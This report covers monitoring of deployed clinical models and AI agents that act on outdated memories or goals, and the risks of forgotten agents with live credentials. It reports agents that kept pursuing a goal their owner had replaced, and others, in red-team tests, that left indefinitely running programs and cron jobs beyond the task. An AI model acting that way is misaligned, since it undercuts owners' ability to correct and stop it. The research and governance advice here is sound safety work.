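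Accuracy can be tested directly only against outcomes, which aren't known until later. The standard surveillance definition of sepsis that Shappell and colleagues adapted normally requires at least four days of antibiotics, so a hospital can't confirm most cases until those days have passed. A lender may wait six or twelve months to learn whether a borrower defaults.

Treatment also distorts the outcomes. If an alert leads a doctor to prevent the very thing the model predicted, the alert looks wrong in the records. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, show that a model can therefore seem to get worse because it is doing more good. They propose this correction:

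true share of correct alerts = observed share − (effect of the model on the outcome rate) / (share of patients with an alert)

In a hypothetical hospital with 1,000 patients, 100 have an alert, and 30 of those would fall seriously ill without treatment. Treatment prompted by the alerts prevents serious illness in 15 of those 30, so only 15 of the 100 alerts appear correct in the records. The alerts have lowered the rate of serious illness across all patients by 15 in 1,000, or 0.015. Since 10% of patients had an alert, the corrected share is 0.15 + 0.015/0.10, or 30%.

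The correction worked well in simulations, but it requires a good estimate of how much the treatment helps, and nobody can fully test the assumptions behind that estimate. The hospital could instead hide the alerts for a random group of patients and track their outcomes. That would give cleaner data, but it would mean withholding a warning from people who might need it.

The measured accuracy of sepsis alerts also depends on the unit of counting. For version 2 of Epic's model, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found that 14.5% of alerts were correct when they counted each hospital stay once, but only 4% when they counted every prediction. A hospital that switched from counting stays to counting predictions between reviews would see the share of correct alerts fall sharply, even if the model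 had not changed.

### Where to set the alarm

An automatic monitor needs a limit at which it warns that the model may be failing. Raising the limit reduces false alarms but delays the real one. Wong and colleagues' weekly figures from 2019 and 2020 show how such a monitor would have worked for the 24 hospitals combined. Day 0 is the start of the week of the first COVID-19 case.

| Limit on the share of patients with an alert | False alarms in the eight weeks before | First real alarm |
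|---|---|---|
| 9.5% | 2 | Week starting on day 7 |
| 10% | 0 | Week starting on day 7 |
| 15% | 0 | Week starting on day 14 |
| 20% | 0 | Week starting on day 21 |

The 10% limit is the best of these. It would have raised an alarm once that week's data were complete, about two weeks after the first case and one to two weeks before Michigan's pause. The 20% limit would have raised an alarm no sooner than the nurses did.

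A good limit is easy to choose after the event, though, and pooling 24 hospitals smooths out a lot of chance variation. A single hospital with 400 patients and a normal rate of 9% would have about 36 alerts a day. If patients triggered alerts independently, chance alone would push the count above 40, breaking the 10% limit, on roughly one day in five. A limit of 15% would almost never cause a false alarm there. The hospital could also average over a week, but this would delay detection by a few days.

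In the week starting on day 7, the hospitals had 911 alerts a day, which was normal, but the alert rate had risen because there were fewer patients. Tracking the rate would therefore have shown the change a week earlier than tracking the number of alerts.

A running total detects slow changes better than a fixed limit. Suppose the normal rate is 9% and the monitor adds up only the part of each week's rate above 9.5%. A rate stuck at 9.8% would never reach a 10% limit, but it would add 0.3 points every week and push the total past 1.5 points in the sixth week. A running total therefore suits the ordinary ageing of a model, which can be very gradual. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010. The model produced seven more false alarms and one more missed case per 100 patients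 when it was used on patients from 2017 to 2019.

### What to do when it goes off

The mildest remedy is to *recalibrate* the model, which changes the probability of sepsis assigned to each score but not the ranking of patients. If patients with a score of 6 now have a 3% chance of sepsis, the hospital can correct the probability for that score or raise the alert threshold. Recalibration would not help if the model ranked COVID-19 patients with fever above patients with bacterial sepsis. Correcting the ranking requires retraining, but in April 2020 there were only a few weeks of relevant records, and the original Epic model had fixed weights.

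A hospital can also restrict a model. It might hide alerts for patients with confirmed COVID-19, though slow test results would have made this difficult in the spring of 2020. Or it might keep calculating scores without displaying them, so that the committee can check them against later outcomes.

Switching the alerts off is the fastest remedy, and the hospital can do it without diagnosing the fault. The harm depends on how many useful warnings are lost. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that an outside test of Epic's original model found that it caught 33% of sepsis cases and that 12% of its alerts were correct. Doctors had presumably already noticed some of the cases it caught. With a weak model and exhausted nurses, pausing the alerts seems sensible even if many of the extra alerts were accurate. It would be much harder to defend if the model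 caught 90% of cases.

*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) gives a rule for when to recalibrate or retrain a model. The system measures how much this year's data differ from those of recent years. If the change is small, it does nothing. If the change is moderate, it recalibrates only if the predicted probabilities have become inaccurate. If the change is large, it retrains the model, and also recalibrates if accuracy has already fallen. The paper counts the burden of recalibrating as 1 unit, retraining as 5 and doing both as 6.

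They also measure how unsteady a model is, by adding up the yearly changes in two quantities and taking the average:

volatility = average of ( |Aₜ − Aₜ₋₁| + |Cₜ − Cₜ₋₁| )

A is the AUC in year t, and C is the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes. The study tried four policies on about 1.35 million loans, with yearly tests from 2010 to 2018.

| Policy | Average AUC | Volatility | Cost |
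|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Follow the rule | 0.641 | 0.029 | 12 |

The rule achieved about 62% of the AUC improvement from yearly retraining, at 27% of the cost. It retrained once and recalibrated twice, which accounts for 7 of its 12 cost units, and the other 5 presumably cover the initial training. Recalibrating every year made the model less stable than leaving it unchanged, probably because each correction adjusted too much to one year's noise.

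The result is promising, but it rests on only nine yearly tests, and the uncertainty ranges for volatility overlap. Rahman and Tabassum also chose the rule's limits using the same nine years on which they tested it. Low volatility isn't good in itself, since a model that guessed at random every year would have low volatility too. They counted the work of updating but not the harm from wrong predictions, which would matter far more in a hospital. The rule also depends on knowing each year's outcomes by the time of the decision, whereas Michigan had to decide within weeks.

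### What US regulators ask for after release

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including many AI products. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. Such reports are better suited to a broken pump than to a model that has become slightly less accurate over time, because no one can detect that change from a single patient's record.

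Updating a model can require a new review if the change to the device is significant. A manufacturer can avoid this with a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes what it may change, how it will test the change and what result counts as a pass. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. For example, it might retrain a model every year as long as the new version performs better than the old one on data from recent patients. The FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts have agreed on five guiding principles for these plans, according to *A decade of review in global regulation and research*.

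A plan makes retraining easier, but someone still has to notice that the model needs it. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a study which found that only about 9% of FDA-approved healthcare AI models came with a plan for monitoring after release.

The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledged the gap, noting that many AI devices are tested mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are "not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". The agency asked how people measure performance in practice, what prompts them to investigate further, and how they respond when performance falls. Comments were due by 1 December 2025. The request stated that it was for discussion and set no new policy.

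Hospitals also face some pressure from the Joint Commission, which accredits them in the United States. In June 2026 it launched a certification for responsible use of AI that covers monitoring, but HIT Consultant (2026) reports that the certification is voluntary.

### How many hospitals check

A Health Affairs study, reported by Healthcare Dive, found that 61% of American hospitals using predictive models had tested the models' accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals with more money, and those that built their own models, were more likely to check. By 2024, 79% of hospitals with predictive AI reported evaluating or monitoring at least some of it after installation, and 18% did not know whether they did. Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* found that 92% of health systems evaluated outside AI tools before using them, but it covered only 25 executives,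 whose methods ranged from formal tests to small pilots.

Local checks matter because the same alert threshold can catch different shares of sepsis cases at different hospitals. Wong and colleagues tested version 2 of the Epic model at four health systems in their 2026 study. The threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A hospital that copied Emory's threshold of 37 could miss many patients that a threshold of 14 would catch.

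Version 2 was more accurate than the original at all four, although staff would still have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours. As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 healthcare organisations were using Version 2. More than 100 were still using the original.

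## AI agents that act on outdated memories and instructions

An AI agent that works for one person for months collects hundreds of notes, and each can go out of date separately, so no version number or retraining date shows how current the agent is. A hospital, by contrast, can look up which version of Epic's sepsis model it runs and decide when to replace it.

A language model retains nothing from one conversation to the next, so ordinary software around it has to provide an agent's memory. This software saves notes during a conversation, such as "rides a bike to work", and adds a few of them to the model's input when a later request seems related. The owner usually puts the agent's goal and rules in a *system prompt*. By contrast with the notes, the model receives this text at the start of every conversation, whether or not the instructions in it still apply.

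### Why an old note can outrank a new one

Memory systems commonly pick notes by similarity. A separate model turns each text into a long list of numbers, and texts on the same subject get similar lists. If q is the list for the request and m the list for a note, the usual score is

similarity = (q · m) / ( |q| × |m| )

The top line multiplies the two lists item by item and adds up the results. Dividing by |q| and |m|, the magnitudes of the lists, removes the effect of their overall scale. The model then receives the notes with the highest scores. The formula does not account for a note's age.

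Chao and colleagues describe a user who enjoys cycling to work every day and asks an assistant to recommend some gear. Months later, the user has broken a leg playing basketball and asks how to recover. Neither message cancels the other, and the second doesn't mention cycling. If the user then asks for a commuting plan, the cycling note might score 0.8 for relevance and the leg note 0.3 (invented figures), because only the cycling note is about getting to work.

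Favouring recent notes doesn't solve this. A bonus of 0.6 for notes from the past week would raise the leg note to 0.9, above the bicycle note. But it would also raise a note about last night's film from 0.25 to 0.85, and most of what the model reads would soon be trivial.

Chao and colleagues measured the problem in LightMem, the best of five existing memory systems they tested. When they asked directly about an old fact, the outdated note ranked first in 88.2% of cases and the newer one in only 5.2%. The newer note was in the top 20 in 77.5% of cases, but LightMem answered incorrectly in 56.1% of those. LightMem could have updated the old note earlier, when it stored the new fact. The old note was among the three closest matches 60.5% of the time, but LightMem classified only 3.3% of those old notes as needing an update.

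### Changes that nobody announces

STALE, the benchmark that Chao and colleagues published in May 2026, contains 400 scenarios like the injured cyclist's. In half of them, both statements concern the same fact, as in the move from Seattle to Portland. In the other half, a change in one part of life affects another, as the broken leg affects the commute. A language model drafted the scenarios, and human experts reviewed and edited them. The researchers then placed the two statements within up to 150,000 tokens (roughly 110,000 words) of unrelated conversation.

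Each scenario has three questions, for a total of 1,200. For the cyclist, the direct question is whether the user still cycles to work. The second is a request for a maintenance plan, based on the outdated premise that the user rides every day. The third is an open request for this week's commuting plan, with no mention of the bicycle or the leg. The table averages the two halves of the benchmark.

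| System | Direct question | False assumption | Open request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 33.0% | 1.5% | 32.8% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

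Qwen3.5-9B scored 14.6%, GPT-5.4-nano 9.8%, MiniMax-M2.5 5.5% and Llama 3.3 70B 2.6%. The other four memory systems (Zep, LiCoMemory, A-mem and mem-0) did slightly worse than GPT-4o-mini with no memory system. These scores describe the models of early 2026.

The false-assumption questions lower the totals. Without them, Gemini 3.1 Pro would have averaged about 72%. They are a harsh test, since someone with a broken leg may still want a maintenance plan for a bicycle. But people's requests often contain assumptions that are no longer true, and a model that can state the correct fact when asked directly is of limited use if it fails to apply that fact when a request implies the opposite.

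### Correcting the notes or correcting the answer

CUPMem, in the last row of the table, is a prototype by Chao and colleagues that resolves conflicts between old notes and a new fact when the fact arrives. It files notes by area of life, such as health or location. After a message about a broken leg, it searches the notes on health and on other areas that an injury could affect. A language model then marks each old note as valid, outdated, replaced or uncertain, and the agent may base its answers only on valid ones. The outdated notes stay on file as history, which is useful because they may apply again once the leg heals.

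This raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%, well above that of a much stronger model without it. However, a language model has to do extra work whenever new information comes in, even if nobody ever asks about it. Performance was weaker on open requests, where the score was only 37.5%.

When a new fact directly replaces an old one, simply overwriting the old one can work as well as a more elaborate method. *TEPA* (2026) tested this case and found that keeping only the latest value gave 89% correct answers, the same as the paper's method of revoking old memories. Without revocation, that method got 63%, and keeping every statement got 58%. Overwriting works for a new phone number because it belongs in the same slot as the old one. It would not update a memory about riding a bicycle when the user breaks a leg, because those facts belong in different slots.

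Keeping old versions of a statement in an agent's memory reduces accuracy even when the current version comes first. *StaleBench* (2026) compared two ways of organising memory, both of which put the same statement first for all 468 questions. When the notes showed no dates, the model's accuracy differed by 65.6 percentage points between the two, purely because of what else came with that statement.

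In *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, Sun and He (2026) studied why open requests are so difficult. In their example, a user who has moved from Seattle to Austin asks for weekend ideas, and the agent drafts a list still based on the user living in Seattle. A checker that looks for false statements finds none, because the draft never mentions where the user lives. Their checkers caught 44% to 100% of outdated assumptions that the draft or the question made explicit, but only 6% to 38% of those in open requests.

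Their system therefore starts with a list of what has changed about the user and tests the draft against each change. It scored 73.6% on STALE, compared with 68.6% for their previous version. A control with the same evidence and the same number of model calls reached 69.2%, so the method accounts for most of the gain. It needs about six extra model calls per question, and it brought no improvement on a separate, harder set of 120 scenarios. Its STALE score is higher than CUPMem's, but a much newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, wrote the drafts.

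*TRACE* (2026) reports even higher scores, about 90% for a Gemini model on two of three groups of STALE's indirect changes. But a comparison method called Static scored 70% to 78% on those groups, while Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 46% on the indirect changes in the original test, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

### Noticing an error and acting on it

An agent can recognise that a note is wrong and still follow it. In *When Memory Lies*, Sun and Zhang (2026) measured recognition and action separately in a simple game where an agent crosses a frozen lake of eight by eight squares without stepping into a hole. The agent's memory held 64 notes, each marking one square as safe or dangerous. The researchers then turned some ice into holes and some holes into ice. When the changes were clustered, about 14% of the notes became wrong.

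In the first task, models compared each note with the current grid. When they received the grid as text, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and GLM-5.1 all had average F1 scores above 0.88 out of 1. When they received it as a picture, scores ranged from 0.887 for Qwen to 0.067 for GLM. GLM flagged "safe" notes as outdated about 5% of the time whether the square was ice or a hole, which suggests it was hardly using the picture.

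In the second task, the models had to cross the lake. The table shows how often they died in the setting with clustered changes, using text. Each figure covers 250 attempts.

| Model | No memory | Unchecked memory | Memory after a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 74.4% | 31.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.0% | 49.6% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 8.0% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.6% | 21.6% | 10.0% |

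GPT-4o's fatal attempts with unchecked memory lasted 8.5 steps on average, while its successful crossings took 14.5. It walked into holes that its notes marked as safe, even though the current grid showed the holes.

The check went through the notes in batches of ten and removed those that contradicted the grid. Batching takes seven model calls instead of 64 but is slightly less accurate. The check prevented most of the extra deaths for GPT-4o and Claude, but perfect labels from the researchers did not improve GPT-4o's results any further. GPT-4o's remaining errors came from how it chose its moves. In some runs it still stepped into a hole that had once been ice, even though the check had caught nearly all the wrong notes.

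The game puts memory at a disadvantage because the agent could always see the whole grid. Even perfect notes would have added no information, and having no memory was the safest option for all four models. Real agents keep notes because they can't see everything at once.

### How a newer date misleads larger models

*The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) tests whether larger models are better at ignoring outdated notes, using four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In a typical scenario, the current calendar shows a meeting in Room B, a stored note gives Room A, and the model has to choose a room. When only the old note was available, all four models followed it at least 92% of the time. This is unsurprising, and the scenarios with both sources are more informative.

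| Model size | Followed a plain old note | Followed an old note made to look current |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 19% | 63% |
| 1.7 billion | 0% | 72% |
| 4 billion | 0% | 93% |
| 8 billion | 0% | 100% |

The three larger models ignored the plain note. But the largest was the easiest to fool once the researchers disguised the note, mainly by dating it later than the calendar entry. A difference of one day was enough. The larger models read dates more accurately, which is probably why a wrong date misled them more.

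Preferring the later of two entries is a reasonable rule, and a person might do the same. The result is more a warning about dates than about model size. A memory system could produce misleading dates by accident if it stamps each note with the day it last copied or summarised the note, instead of the day the user supplied the fact.

Hu and Ramachandran also compared remedies. When the old and current entries appeared side by side and unmarked, accuracy was between 37% and 49%. Adding a source and date to each entry raised it to 90% and 95% for the two larger models, but only to 79% and 72% for the models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Removing the outdated entry beforehand gave at least 95% at every size. Instructing the model to prefer the newest authoritative source had little effect and sometimes made results worse. All four models are small by current standards, and the "calendar"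 was fixed text in the prompt, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a leading model with live tools would behave.

### A payment to a stranger

The repairs described so far work only if the agent gets some sign of the change, such as a new message or a view of the current grid. Databases often change without giving an agent either. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that repays a user's friend for dinner through the payment app Venmo. The agent looks up the friend's phone number in the contacts, finds the matching account, sends the money and saves the account as a shortcut. Later the number passes to a different contact. The next time the user asks, the agent skips the lookup and pays the wrong person.

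Ren and Zhang built a benchmark, StaleWorld, from 787 tasks in simulated apps for payments, email, music and the like. An agent did each task six times. In one version nothing changed, and in the other the researchers silently edited the database after the third attempt. Comparing the two versions separates the effect of the edit from that of practice:

effect = (after − before, with the edit) − (after − before, without it)

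With ordinary memory, average success fell from 78.4% to 18.4% in the edited version and rose from 78.6% to 83.4% in the other. The effect is the difference between these two changes, −64.8 percentage points. An agent with no memory lost only 2.8 points.

To fix this, they store each shortcut with the facts it depends on. For the dinner payment, these include the phone number, the contact it belongs to and that contact's payment account. Before reusing the shortcut, the software looks up these facts again. If they all match, the agent uses the shortcut. Otherwise, it solves the task from scratch. The lookups take little compute because they don't need a language model.

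The success rates and costs below come from the 700 tasks that the researchers had written such checks for. The wrong-target figures come from 849 attempts at tasks that involved an action, such as a payment or a text message. Cost is an index that combines model calls, lookups and the amount of text.

| | Success, no edit | Success after edit | Actions on a wrong target | Cost per success after edit |
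|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 72.4% | 68.9% | 1 | 219 |
| Ordinary memory | 83.4% | 18.4% | 143 | 379 |
| Memory with rechecking | 80.7% | 70.6% | 1 | 163 |

When nothing had changed, rechecking cost about 5% more per success than ordinary memory and succeeded slightly less often. That is a small extra cost for avoiding 142 payments and messages to the wrong people. Irrelevant changes caused no false alarms in 3,271 checks.

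Whether a recheck is worthwhile depends on three costs and on p, the chance that the shortcut is still valid. It beats solving the task afresh when

cost of checking < p × (cost of solving − cost of reusing)

If solving a problem takes 200 units of work, reusing a shortcut takes 20, and the shortcut is valid nine times in ten, checking it first is worthwhile as long as the check takes fewer than 162 units. If the shortcut is valid only one time in ten, the limit falls to 18. For a question such as the total of a long list of payments, checking every item takes as much work as adding them up again, so the agent might as well start afresh.

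Ren and Zhang also tried timers that discarded a note after two, three or four attempts. In longer runs with changes at random times, the best timer gave 70.1% success after a change. An extended version of rechecking, which also told the agent what had changed, gave 89.1% at about 60% of the cost. As with the timers on mines, a short setting discarded notes that were still good, and a long one left bad notes in use.

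The checks cover only what their designers thought to include. For the user's most-played song, the smaller check looked at the top three songs and at whether the list had gained or lost any, so it missed all 18 cases in which a song from below the top three moved to first place. A full scan caught all 18 but needed about three times as many lookups. The researchers also had a language model write its own checks for 87 unfamiliar tasks. After the edits, that agent succeeded 55.9% of the time, barely more than its 55.2% without memory, though at lower cost.

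Even a perfect recheck would confirm only that the money is going to the right friend. If the friend has since accepted cash for the debt, every stored fact still matches, but the goal is out of date and the agent pays money that is no longer owed.

### Agents that abandon a goal too easily

Research on agents' goals has mostly studied the opposite failure, *goal drift*, in which an agent gradually abandons a goal it should have kept. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt set a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. The agent then received news reports and emails from dissatisfied investors that favoured profit, but nobody with authority changed the goal.

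The drift score was the fall in the share of the budget that went to suitable companies. If an agent invested 80% of its budget in line with its goal when left alone and 60% under pressure, its drift was 0.2. With a plain prompt and profit as the goal, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Telling the agent that profit was its "one and only goal" and that it should ignore emissions reduced drift substantially in every model.

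Another of their tests comes closer to a stale objective. The agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached a set size, then switch to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted heavily after a profit phase of only 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought an unsuitable share in 240 runs. Agents were generally worse at selling what they had bought for the old goal than at buying for the new one.

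Arike and colleagues think agents tend to copy the pattern of their own earlier behaviour. When they replaced the temporary phase with an equally long stretch of one repeated token, drift mostly stayed low, so the length of the text was not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's replies with meaningless sentences, it increasingly produced nonsense itself. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and the researchers describe it as suggestive.

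Newer models resist pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found essentially no drift over 30 steps in GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But when a model took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted, it often drifted too. Only the two GPT-5 models recovered consistently.

### When steadfastness becomes the problem

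Menon and colleagues also changed the models' goal after 15 steps, from maximising profit to minimising emissions. They rewrote the system prompt but sent no message about the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, though Claude usually switched when it could reason at length first.

Those two models had therefore resisted the investors' pressure and then kept pursuing a goal that their owner had replaced. Copying their own past behaviour would explain both results, because a model that does this continues with its earlier goal whether or not that goal is still valid.

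The usual remedies for drift could make this worse. Instructing an agent to pursue a single goal and ignore everything else also means instructing it to ignore signs that the goal no longer applies. Arike and colleagues used their forceful prompt in all the switching tests, so their results can't show whether it made switching harder. Menon and colleagues warn that agents that are more resistant to drift may lack *corrigibility*, the readiness to accept correction from the people responsible for them. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) says that a useful agent persists through setbacks but must not treat an order to stop as another setback to overcome.

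Making an agent less certain of its goal, as in inverse reward design, gives it less reason to resist correction, but may also make it more likely to abandon a goal it should keep after reading a persuasive email.

Suppose an agent receives 200 messages a year that urge it to change course, and ten of them reflect a real change in what its owner wants. If it follows 10% of the messages, whether or not they reflect a real change, it makes 19 unwarranted changes and misses nine of the ten real ones. If it follows half, it misses only five but makes 95 unwarranted changes. To reduce both errors, it has to tell the messages apart, for example by accepting a new goal only through a channel that the owner controls. GPT-5.1 resisted the emails and obeyed the new system prompt, which shows that one model can do both. However, an agent that relies on such a channel will still miss any change that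 nobody remembers to announce there.

### Tasks that lose their purpose midway

Few published tests seem to cover what an agent does when its task loses its purpose partway through and nobody tells it. In the investment tests, the researchers either stated in the prompt when the temporary goal would end or rewrote the prompt. In the work on intent drift, users withdrew their own requests. STALE includes unannounced changes, but it tests how a model answers a new question afterwards, not whether the model stops a task it has already begun.

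The clearest example is an anecdote in *When "No Worries" Went Wrong* (Khalastchi, 2026) about an office robot called Alice. A host asked Alice to let him know when a visitor arrived. The visitor found the host on his own, and about ninety seconds into their conversation Alice rolled up and announced the visitor's arrival. Alice's information was correct, so rechecking it would not have prevented the announcement. The software stored the condition for making the announcement but not the reason for it.

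Khalastchi suggests keeping a short record of each task, separate from the agent's changing plans. The record would state the result the person wanted and the events that should mark the task as complete, cancelled or expired, or prompt a question. For Alice, seeing the host and the visitor together would have been such an event.

The agent would still have to be careful about guessing an instruction's purpose. If the host had wanted a formal announcement, Alice would have been right to make it. Khalastchi argues that the robot shouldn't silently cancel an explicit instruction because of a purpose it has only inferred. Dropping every task after a set time wouldn't work either, because some old obligations still matter. In doubtful cases, the agent can ask the person who set the task, if that person is still there to reply.

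## Forgotten AI agents that keep their access

An AI agent whose project has ended can still read files, send messages or spend money whenever something starts it. It may have nobody to ask whether its task is still wanted, because the people who set it up have moved to other work. The office robot Alice, by contrast, could have asked its host whether he still wanted the announcement.

### What keeps an agent going

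*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways that OpenClaw, an open-source program for running a personal agent, can start an agent without a person. A *heartbeat* wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default, or 17,520 times a year, to work through a checklist. A *cron job* starts a particular task at a set time, such as a briefing at seven every morning. Many company agents start when an email arrives or a database changes. Others have a *webhook*, a web address that starts a program when it receives a message. All of these work the same way whether or not the project is still going.

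The agent also needs *credentials*, the passwords, keys and tokens that let it into other systems. The personnel department can close an employee's accounts on the day they leave, but an agent has no leaving date unless somebody recorded one. If the agent uses its creator's account, closing that account will stop it, though perhaps halfway through a task. If it has its own account, it keeps working after its creator has gone.

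Neither ends unless someone deliberately ends it. Tal Baron, who runs the security company Arrakis Security, says that when an agent falls out of use, "nobody removes anything, because in most companies nobody owns it".

### How many agents sit idle

*Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Arrakis examined thousands of agents in its customers' live systems over 12 weeks. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days, and 44% had not run in 180 days. Of all the agents examined, 19% used keys and tokens that never expire.

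Some of these agents may simply be between scheduled runs, since companies run certain agents only monthly or quarterly. The table shows how far such schedules could explain the figures, assuming that agents run at regular intervals and that the check falls on a random day.

| If every agent ran | Idle for over 60 days | Idle for over 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 0% | 0% |
| Quarterly | 34% | 0% |
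| Yearly | 84% | 51% |
| What Arrakis found | 76% | 44% |

Quarterly schedules can't explain the result. Yearly schedules could explain it only if nearly every agent ran once a year, which is hard to believe, so most of the 44% were probably out of use.

Arrakis sells security for agents, so it has a reason to find problems, and its customers may differ from other companies. The other available figures have the same weakness. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) reports that Token Security, another vendor, found that 65.4% of "agentic chatbots" had never run since their creation but still had working credentials. There seems to be no independent count. If Token's figure is roughly right, many idle agents are abandoned experiments rather than systems that outlived their purpose.

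Like the unused code at Knight Capital, an idle agent becomes dangerous only when something starts it. About a quarter of the dormant agents in Arrakis's sample, or about one in five of all the enabled agents, had a webhook that would let an outsider start them. These webhooks did not require a digital signature from the sender, and in some cases anyone who knew the address could make the agent run with all its stored access. The figures measure exposure, not how often anyone has used such an agent to steal or damage anything.

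Checks for inactivity miss agents that are still running but no longer needed. An agent that runs every morning for a project that ended last year, for example, counts as active. To find such agents, a company has to ask people whether they still want what the agents do.

### Agents without a stopping condition

Shapira and colleagues gave six agents their own email accounts, files and chat channels, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave. In one set of tests, the researchers tried to get agents stuck in a loop.

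In the first, a researcher asked an agent called Ash to watch its files until they stopped changing. Ash found one recently changed file, waited about three minutes, decided the files were stable and stopped. The request included a stopping condition, which Ash applied sensibly.

The next request had no such condition. The researcher asked Ash to write the time of its latest check into a file and monitor whether the file went out of date. Ash wrote two small programs that would run forever, one to update the file and one to monitor it, and said the setup was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly listed the problems, including that the programs would be hard to stop later. It left the two existing programs running and offered to build a larger version.

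In another test, a researcher told Ash and a second agent, Flux, to reply to each other's messages with a thought and a question. They continued for at least nine days. Without being asked, they designed a procedure for coordinating agents, and Flux created a cron job to check for Ash's messages indefinitely.

The researchers set out to cause these loops, so the tests can't show how often they occur in ordinary use. OpenClaw's timers were also unreliable at the time, and scheduled tasks often failed to start. The nine-day conversation did little damage. It used about 60,000 tokens, which would cost $1.50 even at $25 per million. But the low cost is part of the problem, because no one will check what an agent is doing over a bill that small.

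These tests show how easily a brief request can leave something permanent behind, though none of the people in them had forgotten about the agents. An owner who later deletes the agent may not know that its programs and cron jobs exist.

### A stop button and a retirement are different things

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. The developers of 20 of them described a way to pause or stop the agent. Four agents could act on their own but had no documented way to stop them: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment.

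The index relies on public documents and did not test the agents, so the four may have stop controls that their makers don't describe. Still, an administrator who has to stop an agent quickly depends on that documentation. The index also found that 12 of the 30 agents offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when a customer reached a limit.

Even a stop button that works may end only the current task. If the agent's schedule remains, the agent will start again at the next scheduled time. Perez (2026) adds in *The Law of Stop* that a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere, because an agent's model, tools, credentials and servers often belong to different companies.

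Perez had two language models classify public reports of harm from AI. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. In incidents involving agents where a stop was possible, people mostly lacked the technical means to stop the system, whereas for economic and social harms they mostly lacked the legal authority. The 80% is probably too high, because language models may misread brief news reports and reports seldom mention a quiet shutdown.

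### Retiring a refund agent

Suppose an online shop recalls a kettle that can overheat. It has sold 8,000 at $40 each. It builds an agent that reads emails to a recall address, finds the customer's order and pays $40 without human approval. By the time the recall closes on 30 June, the agent has paid 5,200 customers a total of $208,000. The recall team then disbands, but the agent keeps running.

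In November the shop starts selling a safer kettle under the same name. A customer writes to the old address about a scratch on the new kettle, and the agent finds the order and refunds $40. It has followed its instructions, but the recall is over. A fraudster who discovered the address could take far more. Even if the shop had capped total refunds at $320,000, the price of all the recalled kettles, the fraudster could still take the $112,000 that was never claimed.

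The shop could have avoided this with eight steps, the first four of which belong before the agent's first refund.

| Step | For the refund agent | What may happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | List the agent, its triggers, its accounts and the systems that use its results | Nobody knows what there is to switch off |
| Owner | Name the recall manager and a deputy | Warnings go to someone who has left |
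| Purpose and end date | "Refund kettles from the recalled batch until 30 June" | The agent pays for the new kettle |
| Lease | The owner confirms every week that the recall is open | The agent keeps paying if the recall ends early |
| Triggers | Remove the mailbox rule, schedules and webhooks | An old email address starts it again |
| Credentials | Cancel its keys to payments, email and orders | Anyone who finds a key can use it |
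| Memories and sub-agents | Archive the refund records, delete working notes and retire its helpers | Another agent reuses the recall's rules |
| Final test | Send a claim and try every old key | The shop only assumes that the agent has gone |

*Govern*, part of a voluntary playbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), suggests that an inventory of AI systems include contact names, links to the software and plans for responding to incidents. It suggests listing every system, or at least every high-risk one. RockCyber's *AI Governance Playbook* adds a condition for retiring each system and written instructions for shutting it down without disrupting others.

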